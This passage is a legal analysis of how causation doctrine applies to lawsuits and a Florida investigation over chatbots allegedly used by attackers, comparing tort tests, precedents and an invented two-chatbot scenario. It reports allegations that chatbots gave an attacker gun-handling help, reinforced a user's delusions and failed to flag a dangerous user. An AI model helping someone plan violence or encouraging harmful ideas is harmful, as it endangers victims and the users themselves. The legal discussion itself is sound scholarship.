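The family would probably still lose. The court in *Mitchell* held that the substantial-factor test includes the but-for test. The current instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), has an optional last sentence to that effect, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. According to the accompanying notes, leaving this sentence out can be an error, except when independent forces operate at the same time and each is sufficient to cause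 the harm. Birch wasn't operating on Friday evening, so the company would be entitled to ask the judge to include the sentence. If both chatbots had answered, the judge should leave it out, and the family would probably win on this point.

General Motors made a similar argument in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). A driver blamed a defect in her car for her broken ankles, and the company replied that the crash would have broken them anyway. The California court held that the jury should have received an instruction on that defence. But engineers can reconstruct a crash much more reliably than anyone can work out what a person would have typed next.

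According to the Judicial Council's notes, even a very minor force that does cause harm is a substantial factor. A company whose answer was necessary for the harm therefore can't avoid a finding of factual cause by arguing that the killer was far more to blame.

Other courts are moving away from the substantial-factor test altogether. Garmisa (2021) reported that the highest court in Massachusetts had returned to the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes. The court was partly persuaded by the third Restatement, which had dropped the substantial-factor test. Tory Weigand, a partner at a law firm, had also urged restraint in replacing the but-for test in cases with several causes or defendants. Judges will probably become less receptive to a family's argument if it relies on the vagueness of "substantial factor".

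### British Columbia and *Clements*

OpenAI's lawyers argue that the Tumbler Ridge suits belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). A California court could also keep the suits and apply British Columbia's law. Either way, the leading authority on factual cause would be the Supreme Court of Canada's *Clements v. Clements* (2012).

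Joseph Clements was riding an overloaded motorcycle too fast, with his wife Joan behind him, when a nail fell out of the rear tyre. The tyre deflated, the motorcycle crashed and Joan suffered a severe brain injury. Joseph's expert testified that the crash would have happened even at a lower speed and with a lighter load. The trial judge rejected that conclusion. But he thought the limits of crash reconstruction made it impossible for Joan to prove but-for causation, so he held Joseph liable for materially contributing to the injury.

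The Supreme Court voted seven to two to order a new trial. The majority held that the trial judge had first demanded too much scientific proof and then relaxed the test too far. The ordinary rule is but-for causation on the balance of probabilities, which a judge should apply with "robust common sense" and without insisting on scientific proof. Alder's company would win under that rule, because the court in the invented case knows that the woman would have died anyway.

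In a real case nobody knows that, and *Clements* is more useful to a family than the invented case suggests. A judge may infer from common sense that negligence caused the harm, and the defendant can then argue or call evidence that the harm would have happened anyway. The court also repeated an eighteenth-century maxim that judges should weigh evidence according to what each side had the power to produce. If a company holds the attacker's chats and claims they show he would have looked elsewhere, but declines to produce them, a judge could rely on that maxim to give the claim less weight.

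### Tests that count only what happened

Many people would still say that Alder helped to kill the woman, because the killer used Alder's answer and Birch never gave one. The legal scholar Richard Wright built a test on that intuition in 1985, developing an idea of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the harm.

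To apply the test, an analyst lists the killer's intention, his weapon, the woman's presence and Alder's answer. Together these conditions were enough for the killing to happen. Without Alder's answer, the other three would not have been enough, because the killer would have lacked the information. Birch's answer can't replace it, because Birch never gave one and the set may include only conditions that actually existed. Alder's answer is therefore a cause. If both chatbots had replied, both answers would be causes, because the analyst could build one sufficient set with Alder's answer and another with Birch's.

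Critics reply that on Friday evening Birch was also willing to answer and the killer was ready to ask, so those conditions could arguably replace Alder's answer in the set. Wright responds that the set must be sufficient through a process that actually ran to completion, and the process through Birch never started. Richard Fumerton and Ken Kress objected in 2001 that this kind of sufficiency already relies on the idea of causation, which the test was supposed to explain.

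The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl took a more mathematical approach, in which the analyst first writes down how each event depends on the others. Let A be 1 if Alder answers and 0 if it doesn't. Let B be the same for Birch, P be 1 if the killer finds the page, and H be 1 if the woman dies. He asks Birch only if Alder refuses, and looks for the page only if both refuse:

B = 1 − A

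P = (1 − A) × (1 − B)

H = 1 if A, B or P is 1, and 0 otherwise

In fact, A was 1, B and P were 0, and H was 1. Halpern's 2015 version of the definition has three conditions:

1. The suspected cause and the harm both happened. A and H are both 1, so Alder's answer passes.
2. The harm disappears if the suspected cause changes while some of the other variables stay at their actual values. Changing A to 0 and letting everything else respond makes B equal 1, and the woman still dies. That is the but-for result. But if B and P stay at 0, as they were in fact, changing A to 0 makes H equal 0.
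3. The suspected cause contains nothing superfluous. A is a single variable, so it passes.

Alder's answer is therefore an actual cause. If both chatbots answered and there was no page, changing A while B stays at 1 doesn't save the woman, but changing both A and B does. The pair of answers is then the cause, and Halpern calls each answer part of a cause.

A company should object to the second condition because it assumes that Alder refuses and Birch doesn't answer either, although everyone agrees that Birch would have. That scenario helps to trace how the information reached the killer, but it can't show what a refusal by Alder would have achieved. The result also depends on the choice of variables. If an analyst used a single variable for "he got the information from somewhere", its value would be 1 whatever Alder did, and Alder's answer would no longer count as a cause.

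Neither NESS nor Halpern-Pearl counts a chatbot's answer as a cause if the attacker ignored it. If he already had the information in a notebook and worked from that, the notebook preempted Alder, and Alder's answer isn't a cause under any of the tests here. Applying NESS or Halpern-Pearl therefore requires evidence of what the attacker relied on, such as a copied mistake, but not an estimate of what he would otherwise have done. That makes both tests easier to apply to a chat log than the but-for test, though courts don't ask juries to use either.

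The table shows whether Alder's answer is a factual cause under each test.

| Test | Only Alder answered; Birch and the page were available | Alder and Birch both answered; there was no page |
|---|---|---|
| But-for (section 26) | No | No |
| Multiple sufficient causes (section 27) | No | Yes |
| California's substantial factor | Probably not | Probably |
| Canada's *Clements* | No | Not under the ordinary rule; an exception might apply |
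| NESS | Yes | Yes |
| Halpern-Pearl (2015 version) | Yes | Part of a cause |

### "Someone else would have supplied it"

The best argument for the company is that damages are meant to put the victim in the position she would have been in without the wrong. If Alder had refused, the woman would still have been killed. An English judge said, in a passage that the Supreme Court of Canada quoted in *Clements*, that a negligent defendant is "a wrongdoer only in respect of the damage which he actually causes". If Alder's carelessness deserves punishment, a regulator can fine the company without claiming that the answer made a difference to her.

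The family's best reply is that every supplier could use the same argument, so companies that together made the killing possible could all escape liability by pointing to one another. Alder's company is also using a wrong that Birch's company would have committed to excuse one that it did commit. If a court assumed that Birch would have behaved properly, the web page would be the only alternative left.

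The company has the stronger argument when the substitute was public, quick and almost certain to work. The ordinary but-for test depends on what people would actually have done, rightly or wrongly, so a rival chatbot's probable answer also counts. But the family's case is much stronger when only other chatbots could have given the help, and stronger still when the company has little evidence that the attacker would have asked them.

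OpenAI may have some evidence of that kind about Jesse Van Rootselaar. In a filing that became public on 7 December 2026, the company says she responded to a series of safety messages in autumn 2025 by writing that she disliked the new ChatGPT and would use other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (IT之家, 2026). OpenAI also counts more than 1,800 refusals and accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively.

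OpenAI used the episode to rebut an allegation that an update had made violent content easier to get. The episode could also support an argument about substitution, since she said she was leaving and then mostly did. But it doesn't show that another tool gave her what she wanted, and she may have just spent less time with chatbots. To find out, investigators would need records from any other services she used.

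### When the alternative only reduces damages

In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Elec. Co.* (New Hampshire Supreme Court, 1932), a 14-year-old boy sitting on a high bridge girder lost his balance. He grabbed an electric wire to save himself, and the current killed him. Boys had climbed there for years, and there was evidence that the power company knew.

The company was responsible for the wire but not for his fall. The judges reasoned that if he would have fallen to his death anyway, the company had deprived him only of a life too short to have monetary value in damages. If the fall would have left him disabled, the damages should reflect the lower earnings of a disabled man. According to Casebriefs' *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Elec. Co*, the court left a jury to decide what the fall would have done to him.

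A family might cite *Dillon* to argue that an available substitute reduces damages but never defeats the claim. However, the current in *Dillon* changed how and when the boy died, because the fall would have hurt him in a different way. Alder's answer changed nothing about the woman's death, because Birch's answer was another route to the same killing.

*Dillon* becomes relevant if Alder's answer brought the victim's death forward. Suppose that without the answer, the killer would have changed his plan and killed her on Sunday instead. Alder's answer is then a but-for cause of her death on Saturday, but the company would argue that it shortened her life by only one day.

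Courts do accept some arguments like this. In an example from *Doomed Steamers and Merged Fires* (Dillof, 2014), a careless taxi driver kills a teacher whose incurable cancer would have forced him to retire in six months. The driver owes only six months of lost wages. Dillof would extend that approach to some more controversial cases, but only where the victim would have suffered the same harm anyway. He also limits his argument to "innocent" threats such as disease or lightning, which excludes a killer who would have struck on Sunday.

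English judges have drawn a similar line. In *Baker v Willoughby* (1970), a driver injured a man's leg, and a robber later shot him in the same leg, which surgeons had to amputate. The driver still had to pay as if the shooting had never happened. But in *Jobling v Associated Dairies* (1981), an employer didn't have to pay for lost earnings after the point when an unrelated disease would have stopped the employee working anyway.

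*Tort Law's Temporality Impasse* (Abraham and White, 2025) compared at least half a dozen doctrines about wrongs that happen one after another and found that they are not very consistent. Still, a company would have a hard time persuading a court to award damages for only one day of the woman's life on the grounds that her murderer would have kept trying.

The next table applies these rules to variations on the invented case.

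| What would have happened if Alder had refused | Effect on the family's claim |
|---|---|
| The same killing at the same time, using an answer from Birch | Defeats but-for causation |
| The same killing, using an answer that Birch had already given him | Irrelevant to factual cause under section 27, if no other source was available |
| The killing of the same woman on Sunday | Doesn't defeat the claim, but the company may ask for lower damages |
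| The killing of somebody else on Sunday | Irrelevant |

### When nobody knows which chatbot he used

Suppose instead that Alder, Birch and a third chatbot called Cedar all answered him. His notes copy one of the answers, which no other source could have given, so the court knows that one chatbot's answer was necessary. But he wiped his devices, and nobody can tell which chatbot wrote it.

Canada's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Cook v. Lewis* (1951), after two hunters fired at almost the same time and one of them hit a man. Nobody could prove which hunter had hit him, and the court held both liable. Section 28(b) of the Restatement has a comparable rule. If the victim sues everyone whose wrongful conduct exposed her to the risk, and proves that at least one of them caused the harm, each defendant must prove it wasn't the cause.

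This rule could fit the three chatbots well if all three answers were negligent and the family sued all three companies. It wouldn't help in the original case, because Birch's company did nothing wrong by running a chatbot that would have answered.

Market-share liability is for cases with too many possible defendants to sue them all. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman had developed tumours after her mother took DES, a drug to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and decades later she couldn't prove which one had made her mother's pills. The California court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a percentage of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved it hadn't made the pills. Over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the amount of harm it had caused.

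Market-share liability fits chatbots poorly. A provider's logs usually show which chatbot answered, and chatbots differ in how often they refuse. A popular chatbot with strict safeguards might cause less harm than a small one without them, so market share would be a bad measure of the risk each had created. New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to gun manufacturers for similar reasons in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). It reasoned that guns are not identical and that a maker's share of sales need not match the risk its marketing created. Most importantly, *Sindell* doesn't help a family prove that the killer would have given up if the chatbot had refused, because it addresses only uncertainty about which company's product did the harm.

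The House of Lords went further in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had negligently exposed the same workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. Doctors couldn't tell whose asbestos was responsible. The judges held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the Supreme Court of California had adopted a similar rule for asbestos cancers, under which a plaintiff does not have to prove which company's fibres started the disease.

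Encouragement is the kind of AI contribution most like the asbestos exposure in *Fairchild*. If three chatbots each spent months agreeing with a man's delusions, nobody could say which conversation led him to violence, and a court might think it unfair for all three companies to escape liability. But asbestos was the only plausible cause of the cancer in *Fairchild*, whereas a man's delusions might come from illness, drugs, an online forum or the chatbots.

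That is closer to *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), in which a premature baby went blind after doctors gave him too much oxygen. The oxygen was one of several possible causes, and the House of Lords would not infer that it had caused the blindness merely because it had added to the risk.

The Canadian exception is narrower still. Under *Clements*, a plaintiff can rely on material contribution to risk only when the harm would not have happened but for the negligence of a group of defendants, and each can defeat the ordinary test by naming the others as the possible cause. The exception does not apply in the original invented case because, with the web page available, the woman would have died even if every chatbot had refused. It might apply if both chatbots answered and there was no page, although judges designed it for cases where one wrong was necessary and nobody knows which,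 and here neither answer was necessary.

An earlier decision of the same court, *Resurfice v. Hanke* (2007), might have helped families more. The court suggested that the exception could apply where nobody can prove what a particular person would have done without the negligence. Its example was a blood donor with HIV who might or might not have donated if the Red Cross had warned him properly. Much the same problem arises with an attacker who might or might not have given up after a refusal. The court in *Clements* largely ruled out that use of the exception by limiting it to cases with several wrongdoers.

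According to Mondaq's *The Supreme Court Clarifies Causation Principles in Negligence Cases*, the judges left open what should happen in a mass claim where statistics prove that a defendant injured some members of a group but nobody can tell which ones. Victims of many different attackers could try to bring such a claim against a chatbot company, but they would first need population data on chatbots and violence that researchers don't yet have.

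## Deciding whether the attacker's own choice ends the developer's liability

A family that proves factual cause can still lose, because the company can argue that its chatbot only answered questions and that the killer chose to kill. After Joshi sued over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI's spokesman said "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime" (Claims Journal, 2026). Similar arguments have worked for some magazines, gun makers and websites but failed for others.

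### When a crime breaks the chain

A superseding cause is a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Judges once treated almost any deliberate crime as a superseding cause. Most American courts now look at whether the crime was foreseeable. The third Restatement reaches similar results through the risk standard in Section 29, which limits liability to "harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious".

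The Restatement gives the example of a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. Giving her the gun was negligent because she might shoot someone, so the hunter would be liable for a shooting but not for the broken toe.

Section 34 applies the same standard when another person's act, including a crime, also helped cause the harm. Section 19, which covers negligence itself, recognizes that conduct can be careless because it gives somebody else an opportunity to do wrong. A landlord who ignores a broken lock is careless mainly because a burglar might walk in, so the landlord can hardly argue that a resulting burglary was an unrelated event.

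The same reasoning applies to Alder, the invented chatbot from the previous section. If answering the killer was negligent because he seemed to be planning a murder, the murder is the very harm the answer risked, so his decision to kill doesn't protect the company. Suppose instead that Alder gives a man bad advice about his brakes. He crashes, receives a huge repair bill and shoots the mechanic. Although the advice is a but-for cause of the shooting, it was negligent because it risked a crash, so the company isn't liable for the mechanic's death.

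Arguing that the killer chose to attack will therefore do little to help a company that has already been found negligent. The company's better argument is that answering was reasonable because nobody could have foreseen what this user would do.

How foreseeable an attack is depends on how much information the system had about the user. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people a year ask a chatbot how to load a shotgun, and one of them will use the answer to commit murder. Refusing all of them would be a heavy burden for a small benefit. Now suppose that 500 of the million have spent weeks asking about mass shootings, and the future murderer is one of the 500. The risk in that group is one in 500, which is 2,000 times the risk among all million, although the question about the shotgun is the same.

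### Single answers, magazines and manuals

A chatbot's reply to one factual question resembles a passage in a magazine or a manual. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), a 14-year-old boy died after apparently trying a dangerous sexual practice that Hustler had described. The article had repeatedly warned readers not to try it. A jury found for his mother, but a federal appeals court reversed the verdict because the article did not urge anyone to try the practice.

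The judges in *Herceg* applied a free-speech test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Under that test, the First Amendment protects even speech that advocates crime, unless the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to do so. This affects causation by replacing foreseeability with a standard that is much harder to meet. A family might show that an attack was a foreseeable result of a chatbot's answer and still have no evidence that anyone intended it.

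*Rice v. Paladin* (1997) had the opposite result. Paladin had published a manual for contract killers, and a man who bought it murdered three people in Maryland. For the purposes of its request for judgment without a trial, Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book and that the book had assisted this killer, but it argued that the First Amendment protected it anyway. The appeals court disagreed and sent the case back for trial, and Paladin later settled.

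Paladin's concession makes *Rice* a difficult precedent for families to use, since no chatbot company is likely to concede that it intended to help attackers. The judges added that a jury could have inferred Paladin's intent without the concession, partly from the book's content and marketing, but general-purpose chatbots aren't marketed that way. *Rice* is a closer match when a user describes a planned attack and the chatbot adapts its advice to that plan, which no printed manual can do. Even then, the family would need to show that somebody at the company intended such help.

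*Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992) may be more useful to families in Florida, because it comes from the federal appeals court that covers the state. A magazine ran an advertisement offering a "gun for hire", and a man who wanted his business partner dead answered it. The court upheld a jury's award to the victim's sons, holding that the advertisement's wording should have alerted a careful publisher to the danger and that the murder was foreseeable enough not to break the chain of causation.

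The judges in *Braun* thought the publisher was liable only because the danger was plain from the ad's text, and they did not require it to investigate its advertisers. OpenAI could argue that a question about when a student union is busy reveals no danger. Joshi could answer that ChatGPT had months of other text as context.

### Conversations that continue

In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station popular with teenagers sent a disc jockey driving around the city, broadcast his location, and offered cash to the first listener to reach him. Two teenagers racing to catch him forced another car off the road and killed its driver, Ronald Weirum. California's highest court upheld the verdict against the station and rejected its free-speech defence, reasoning that the First Amendment doesn't excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act".

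The station encouraged the race while it was going on. A chatbot that keeps encouraging a user as he moves closer to violence does something similar, in a two-way conversation with one person. However, the teenagers in *Weirum* were driving recklessly to win a prize and didn't mean to hurt anyone. The station also asked its listeners to hurry. A court could accept all of *Weirum* and still decide that months of agreeable chat didn't invite a murder.

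*James v. Meow Media* (2002) suggests that families' lawsuits may fail if they rely on encouragement alone. A 14-year-old had shot three students dead at a Kentucky high school, and their parents sued the companies behind video games, a film and websites that they blamed for influencing him. A federal appeals court found his reaction to the material too idiosyncratic for the companies to foresee. It added that his deliberate violence would have been a superseding cause even if the companies had owed the victims a duty of care.

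The games in *James* were the same for every player, and their makers learned nothing about the boy from selling them. A chatbot provider's system receives each message before it replies. If a user's messages became steadily more violent, the company would struggle to call a resulting attack idiosyncratic. *James* would be a strong precedent for the company if the user showed no sign of violence, however long the conversation lasted.

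### Knowledge of the user

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose after a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub for the Islamic State. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law against aiding terrorism, because the group had used their services to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. They had supplied the same service to everyone, and the family hadn't alleged that the gunman used it or that the companies had knowingly and culpably helped with this attack.

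In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico alleged that American gun makers knew some dealers were selling to traffickers and did nothing about it. Federal law protects gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products, so Mexico's suit had to fit an exception for companies that knowingly break gun laws. Mexico argued that the makers had aided the dealers' illegal sales. The Court again ruled unanimously for the companies, finding that Mexico had alleged indifference but hadn't identified particular illegal sales the makers had aided.

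Chatbot companies will cite both decisions, but neither settles a negligence claim. Both interpret federal statutes and concern aiding and abetting, which requires more deliberate wrongdoing than carelessness. The Court agreed to consider proximate cause in the Mexican case but then found it unnecessary to do so. Mexico's theory ran from the makers through distributors, dealers and smugglers to the cartels, whereas a chatbot's answer goes directly to the user.

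The decisions are strongest where the company knows only that some of its many users are violent, and weaker where its systems hold months of messages from one user or its employees have read them. Whether OpenAI should have told police about such a user is a separate question, because the company can be negligent in the answers it gave even if it had no duty to warn anyone.

In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court held that a gun seller who knows that a buyer is drunk can be liable to the victim, even though the buyer is the one who fires. A man who had been drinking heavily bought a rifle at a K-Mart store. The clerk couldn't read his handwriting on the federal form and filled in another for him. The buyer then shot Deborah Kitchen, his former girlfriend, and left her paralysed.

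A clerk's knowledge counts as the store's knowledge. It is far less clear that OpenAI knows whatever a user types to ChatGPT, and Joshi alleges that no human reviewer saw Ikner's conversations. OpenAI can argue that it was like the gun makers, who never met the killers. The family answers that a company shouldn't benefit from replacing clerks with software that nobody supervises. In a negligence claim, the family can also rely on what OpenAI should have known, which can be enough.

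The table compares the main precedents with the kind of chatbot case that most resembles each.

| Case | Did the defendant win? | What mattered most | Closest chatbot case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Weirum* | No | The station encouraged a dangerous race while it was happening | The chatbot keeps encouraging a user who is moving towards violence |
| *Herceg* | Yes | A general article with warnings and no urging | One factual answer that anybody would have received |
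| *Braun* | No | The danger was plain from the advertisement | The user's request makes the plan obvious |
| *Rice* | No, on appeal | The publisher conceded that it meant to help criminals | A service designed to help criminals |
| *James* | Yes | Nobody could foresee this boy's reaction | Long use with no sign of violence |
| *Taamneh* | Yes | The same service for everyone, with no knowing help in this attack | The company knows only that some users are violent |
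| *Smith & Wesson* | Yes | Indifference to illegal sales that Mexico didn't identify | Staff know of misuse in general but take no part in it |
| *Kitchen* | No | The seller knew this buyer's condition | Staff know that this user is dangerous, and the chatbot still helps |

One set of conversations can resemble several of these cases. An answer about a gun may resemble *Herceg* in the first week and *Braun* in the last, after the user has described what he wants to do.

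### What *Garcia* decided

Megan Garcia's suit over her son's suicide gave a federal judge the first good opportunity to apply these ideas to a chatbot. Character Technologies, its two founders and Google asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. They relied mainly on the First Amendment, arguing that a chatbot's output is speech and that the Constitution protects even speech that allegedly leads to suicide. Judge Anne Conway's *Order* of May 2025 did not accept that argument at that early stage, Futurism reported.

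On causation, Conway only had to decide whether the facts Garcia alleged, if true, could support her claims. She allowed product-liability claims about the app's design but not about the ideas expressed in it. She reasoned that even if conversations had harmed the boy, they were possible only because of the alleged design defects, which included the failure to check users' ages.

That reasoning lets a family base its case on the company's design decisions, which are easier to describe as negligent than a single sentence from a chatbot. But a jury would still have to decide whether a better design would have changed what happened. An age check, for example, could have kept a 14-year-old off the app, but it would not have kept out Ikner or Soelberg, who were adults.

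*Garcia* is also limited because the user was the person who died. Many courts treat suicide as a deliberate act that can break the chain of causation, so Conway's refusal to dismiss the case helps later plaintiffs. But the ruling doesn't settle what a company owes to strangers whom a user attacks. A company can study its users and learn that some are vulnerable, but it has no contact with most potential victims.

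In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman predicted that the ruling would lead lawyers to file more cases, and thought it might give plaintiffs "false hope". The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, supported the defendants' attempt to appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warned that if the First Amendment doesn't protect AI output, people could use lawsuits to force developers to remove ideas they dislike. In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal the issue before trial, according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The settlement then ended the case, so no appeals court has reviewed her reasoning.

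### The arguments in *Joshi*

Vandana Joshi's suit is a more direct test, because the user, Ikner, allegedly killed other people. According to CyberScoop, her lawyers allege that ChatGPT's unsafe condition was a "substantial factor" in the injuries and that Ikner's questions, taken together, showed he might be planning an attack at his university. Joshi's *Complaint* also makes the stronger claim that the conversations would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was about to harm others. It alleges that ChatGPT either failed to make the connection or was never designed to.

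OpenAI has asked the federal court in Tallahassee to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known Ikner's plans and had no duty to warn, Law360 reported. The first argument is also a response to the claim that the shooting was within the risk. If nothing in the chats made an attack foreseeable, the risk of one did not make it negligent to answer his questions, and the court need not decide whether his crime was a superseding cause.

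That argument is hard to win at this stage, because the judge has to accept the facts Joshi alleges, including months of chats that touched on mass shootings. OpenAI can still argue that the inference from those facts is unreasonable. People ask about mass shootings for schoolwork or because they are frightened, and many more ask how guns work. The argument will be much stronger if the full record shows that the alarming messages were a few among thousands, spread over many months.

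The argument that OpenAI owed no duty to warn would defeat only the claim that it should have alerted somebody. Joshi also complains about the answers ChatGPT gave, such as its explanation of how to use the guns. Courts are much more willing to impose a duty of care on someone who creates a risk than on someone who fails to prevent another person's crime. OpenAI would have to defeat the claims about ChatGPT's answers on some other ground, such as foreseeability or free speech.

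Joshi has replied that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. What she must prove depends on whether the judge treats the case as being about conduct or speech. If it is about a product with poor safeguards, Joshi has to connect the missing safeguards to her husband's death, and ordinary foreseeability is enough for scope of liability. If it is about what ChatGPT told Ikner, and the judge follows *Herceg*, she would have to show that the words were meant to produce imminent violence. *Braun* offers her a middle position, since the court there treated the advertisement as speech and still upheld liability for negligence.

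In the complaint, Joshi also responds in advance to a possible defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. She argues that ChatGPT communicates actively with users and that OpenAI helped to create what it told Ikner. A court that agreed would treat those answers as OpenAI's own contribution to the chain of events, but one that saw them as other people's information could dismiss the claims based on them without considering causation.

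OpenAI's position on public information could cause some difficulty here. Describing ChatGPT as passing on facts from the web strengthens OpenAI's argument that Ikner could have found them elsewhere, and makes ChatGPT sound more like the kind of service that Section 230 protects. But chatbots usually compose answers to particular questions rather than copy pages.

No ruling on OpenAI's request appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Other cases may depend on the outcome. Mall sues OpenAI in the same federal district and also names Sam Altman personally (*Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*). *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, sued in August. One trial judge's decision wouldn't bind another, but the first detailed ruling on whether a user's murders break the chain of causation would probably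 influence courts well beyond Florida.

### What a criminal case would require

Martin reported that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. Criminal law could treat a company's contribution to a shooting in two ways, and only one depends on what would have happened without the chatbot.

Under Florida's complicity law, a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the one who commits it. The state's standard jury instruction has two main requirements. The defendant must have consciously intended the crime to take place, and must have done or said something that was meant to help or encourage it and actually did.

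That instruction does not require the prosecution to prove that the crime would have failed without the help. The classic authority is an 1894 Alabama case, *State ex rel. Attorney General v. Tally*. Judge John Tally knew that his brothers-in-law had set out to kill a man, and he got a telegraph operator to hold back a message warning the victim. The brothers found the victim and killed him. The court held that Tally's help was enough if it "facilitated a result that would have transpired without it".

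Showing that the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere is therefore a poor defence to a charge of complicity. If a gunman's friend deliberately explains how to load the weapon, the friend is guilty even if the gunman already had the manual. The help must still contribute to the crime in some way, so advice that the gunman never read wouldn't count as aid, although it might be an attempt to help.

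Intent is a much bigger obstacle. A company's intentions are those of the people who act for it, so prosecutors would need evidence that someone at OpenAI wanted Ikner's attack to happen. Evidence that employees knew some users were dangerous would fall far short of this. The allegation that nobody reviewed the chats may help Joshi show that OpenAI's safeguards were careless, but it weakens a criminal case, because employees who had never heard of Ikner could hardly have intended to help him.

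ChatGPT isn't legally a person or an employee, and no American court appears to have convicted a company based on a chatbot's supposed intent. A prosecutor might still argue that ChatGPT's output establishes the required intent. Even if a court accepted that argument, answers that would have been the same for a hunter or a novelist would be weak evidence of an intention to help a murderer.

The second way is to charge the company with causing the deaths itself. In Florida, manslaughter by culpable negligence doesn't require an intent to kill, but it does require an extreme disregard for human life. Causation would also matter again, and prosecutors would have to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt, so uncertainty about what Ikner would have done after a refusal would help OpenAI.

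Words alone can sometimes meet that standard. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to go through with his suicide. He had stopped partway, and the trial judge found that he resumed because she told him to. A chatbot case would be comparable if the chat log showed an attacker abandoning his plan and the chatbot talking him back into it. A factual answer to someone already determined to attack would be very different.

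Espy (2026), in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, reports that Uthmeier has proposed legislation creating criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots "engage in crimes". The proposal suggests he sees gaps in existing law. Even if legislators pass it, it couldn't apply to the 2025 shooting, because the Constitution forbids punishing an act under a criminal law passed afterward.

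### Florida's civil suit and the pending trial

Florida's civil case doesn't need proof of criminal intent. The state's *Complaint*, filed on 1 June 2026 in Highlands County, names several OpenAI companies and Altman. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* described the suit as the first by a state against OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged shortcomings, and reported that it accuses the company of aiding and abetting mass shooters.

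OpenAI could answer that accusation with a defence based on *Taamneh*, but the state also makes other claims. According to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state wants the court to enforce Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, to find that selling ChatGPT in the state is a public nuisance, and to rule that OpenAI breached a duty of care to consumers. A nuisance claim concerns harm to the public as a whole, so evidence about many users could be more relevant to it than one gunman's chats.

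The case spent part of the summer in federal court. A judge in Fort Pierce returned it to the state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Uthmeier applied for a temporary injunction (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). It would bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

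A request for an injunction changes what the state has to show about causation. Uthmeier would normally need to persuade the judge that he is likely to win and that irreparable harm is likely without an order. Showing likely harm requires a prediction about future users, much like the policymaker's calculation. The shooting is some evidence for that prediction, but a ban on ChatGPT for minors could not have prevented an attack by a 20-year-old student.

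The criminal investigation was still open when Uthmeier applied for the injunction. Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, described the investigation as an earlier inquiry that had expanded to cover possible criminal charges. It appears that, by early December, prosecutors had not charged OpenAI and the court had not ruled on the injunction.

Ikner's criminal trial has been delayed again and won't begin until at least June 2027 (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*). Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty, and he has a constitutional right not to incriminate himself, so he is unlikely to testify in Joshi's case while his own is pending. The lawyers in the civil suits may therefore have to argue about what he would have done without ChatGPT before they can question him about it.

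## When the alleged cause is a failure to ban or report

Joshi's suit mostly concerns what ChatGPT told Ikner, while the main allegation in the Tumbler Ridge suits is that OpenAI knew Jesse Van Rootselaar was dangerous and didn't tell the police. The estimate for that allegation depends on what police, relatives or doctors would have done with a warning. Showing that a rival chatbot would have helped her doesn't rebut the allegation, because that help would not have replaced a call to the police.

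### Why an omission needs a different counterfactual

When a chatbot answers a question, investigators can look for traces of the answer in the attack, such as a copied mistake. A report that nobody made leaves no such traces, so investigators first have to describe it, including who would have made it, when, to whom and with what information. A report that gives police a name, an address and 30 pages of chats is a different baseline from one that gives them an email address and a one-line summary.

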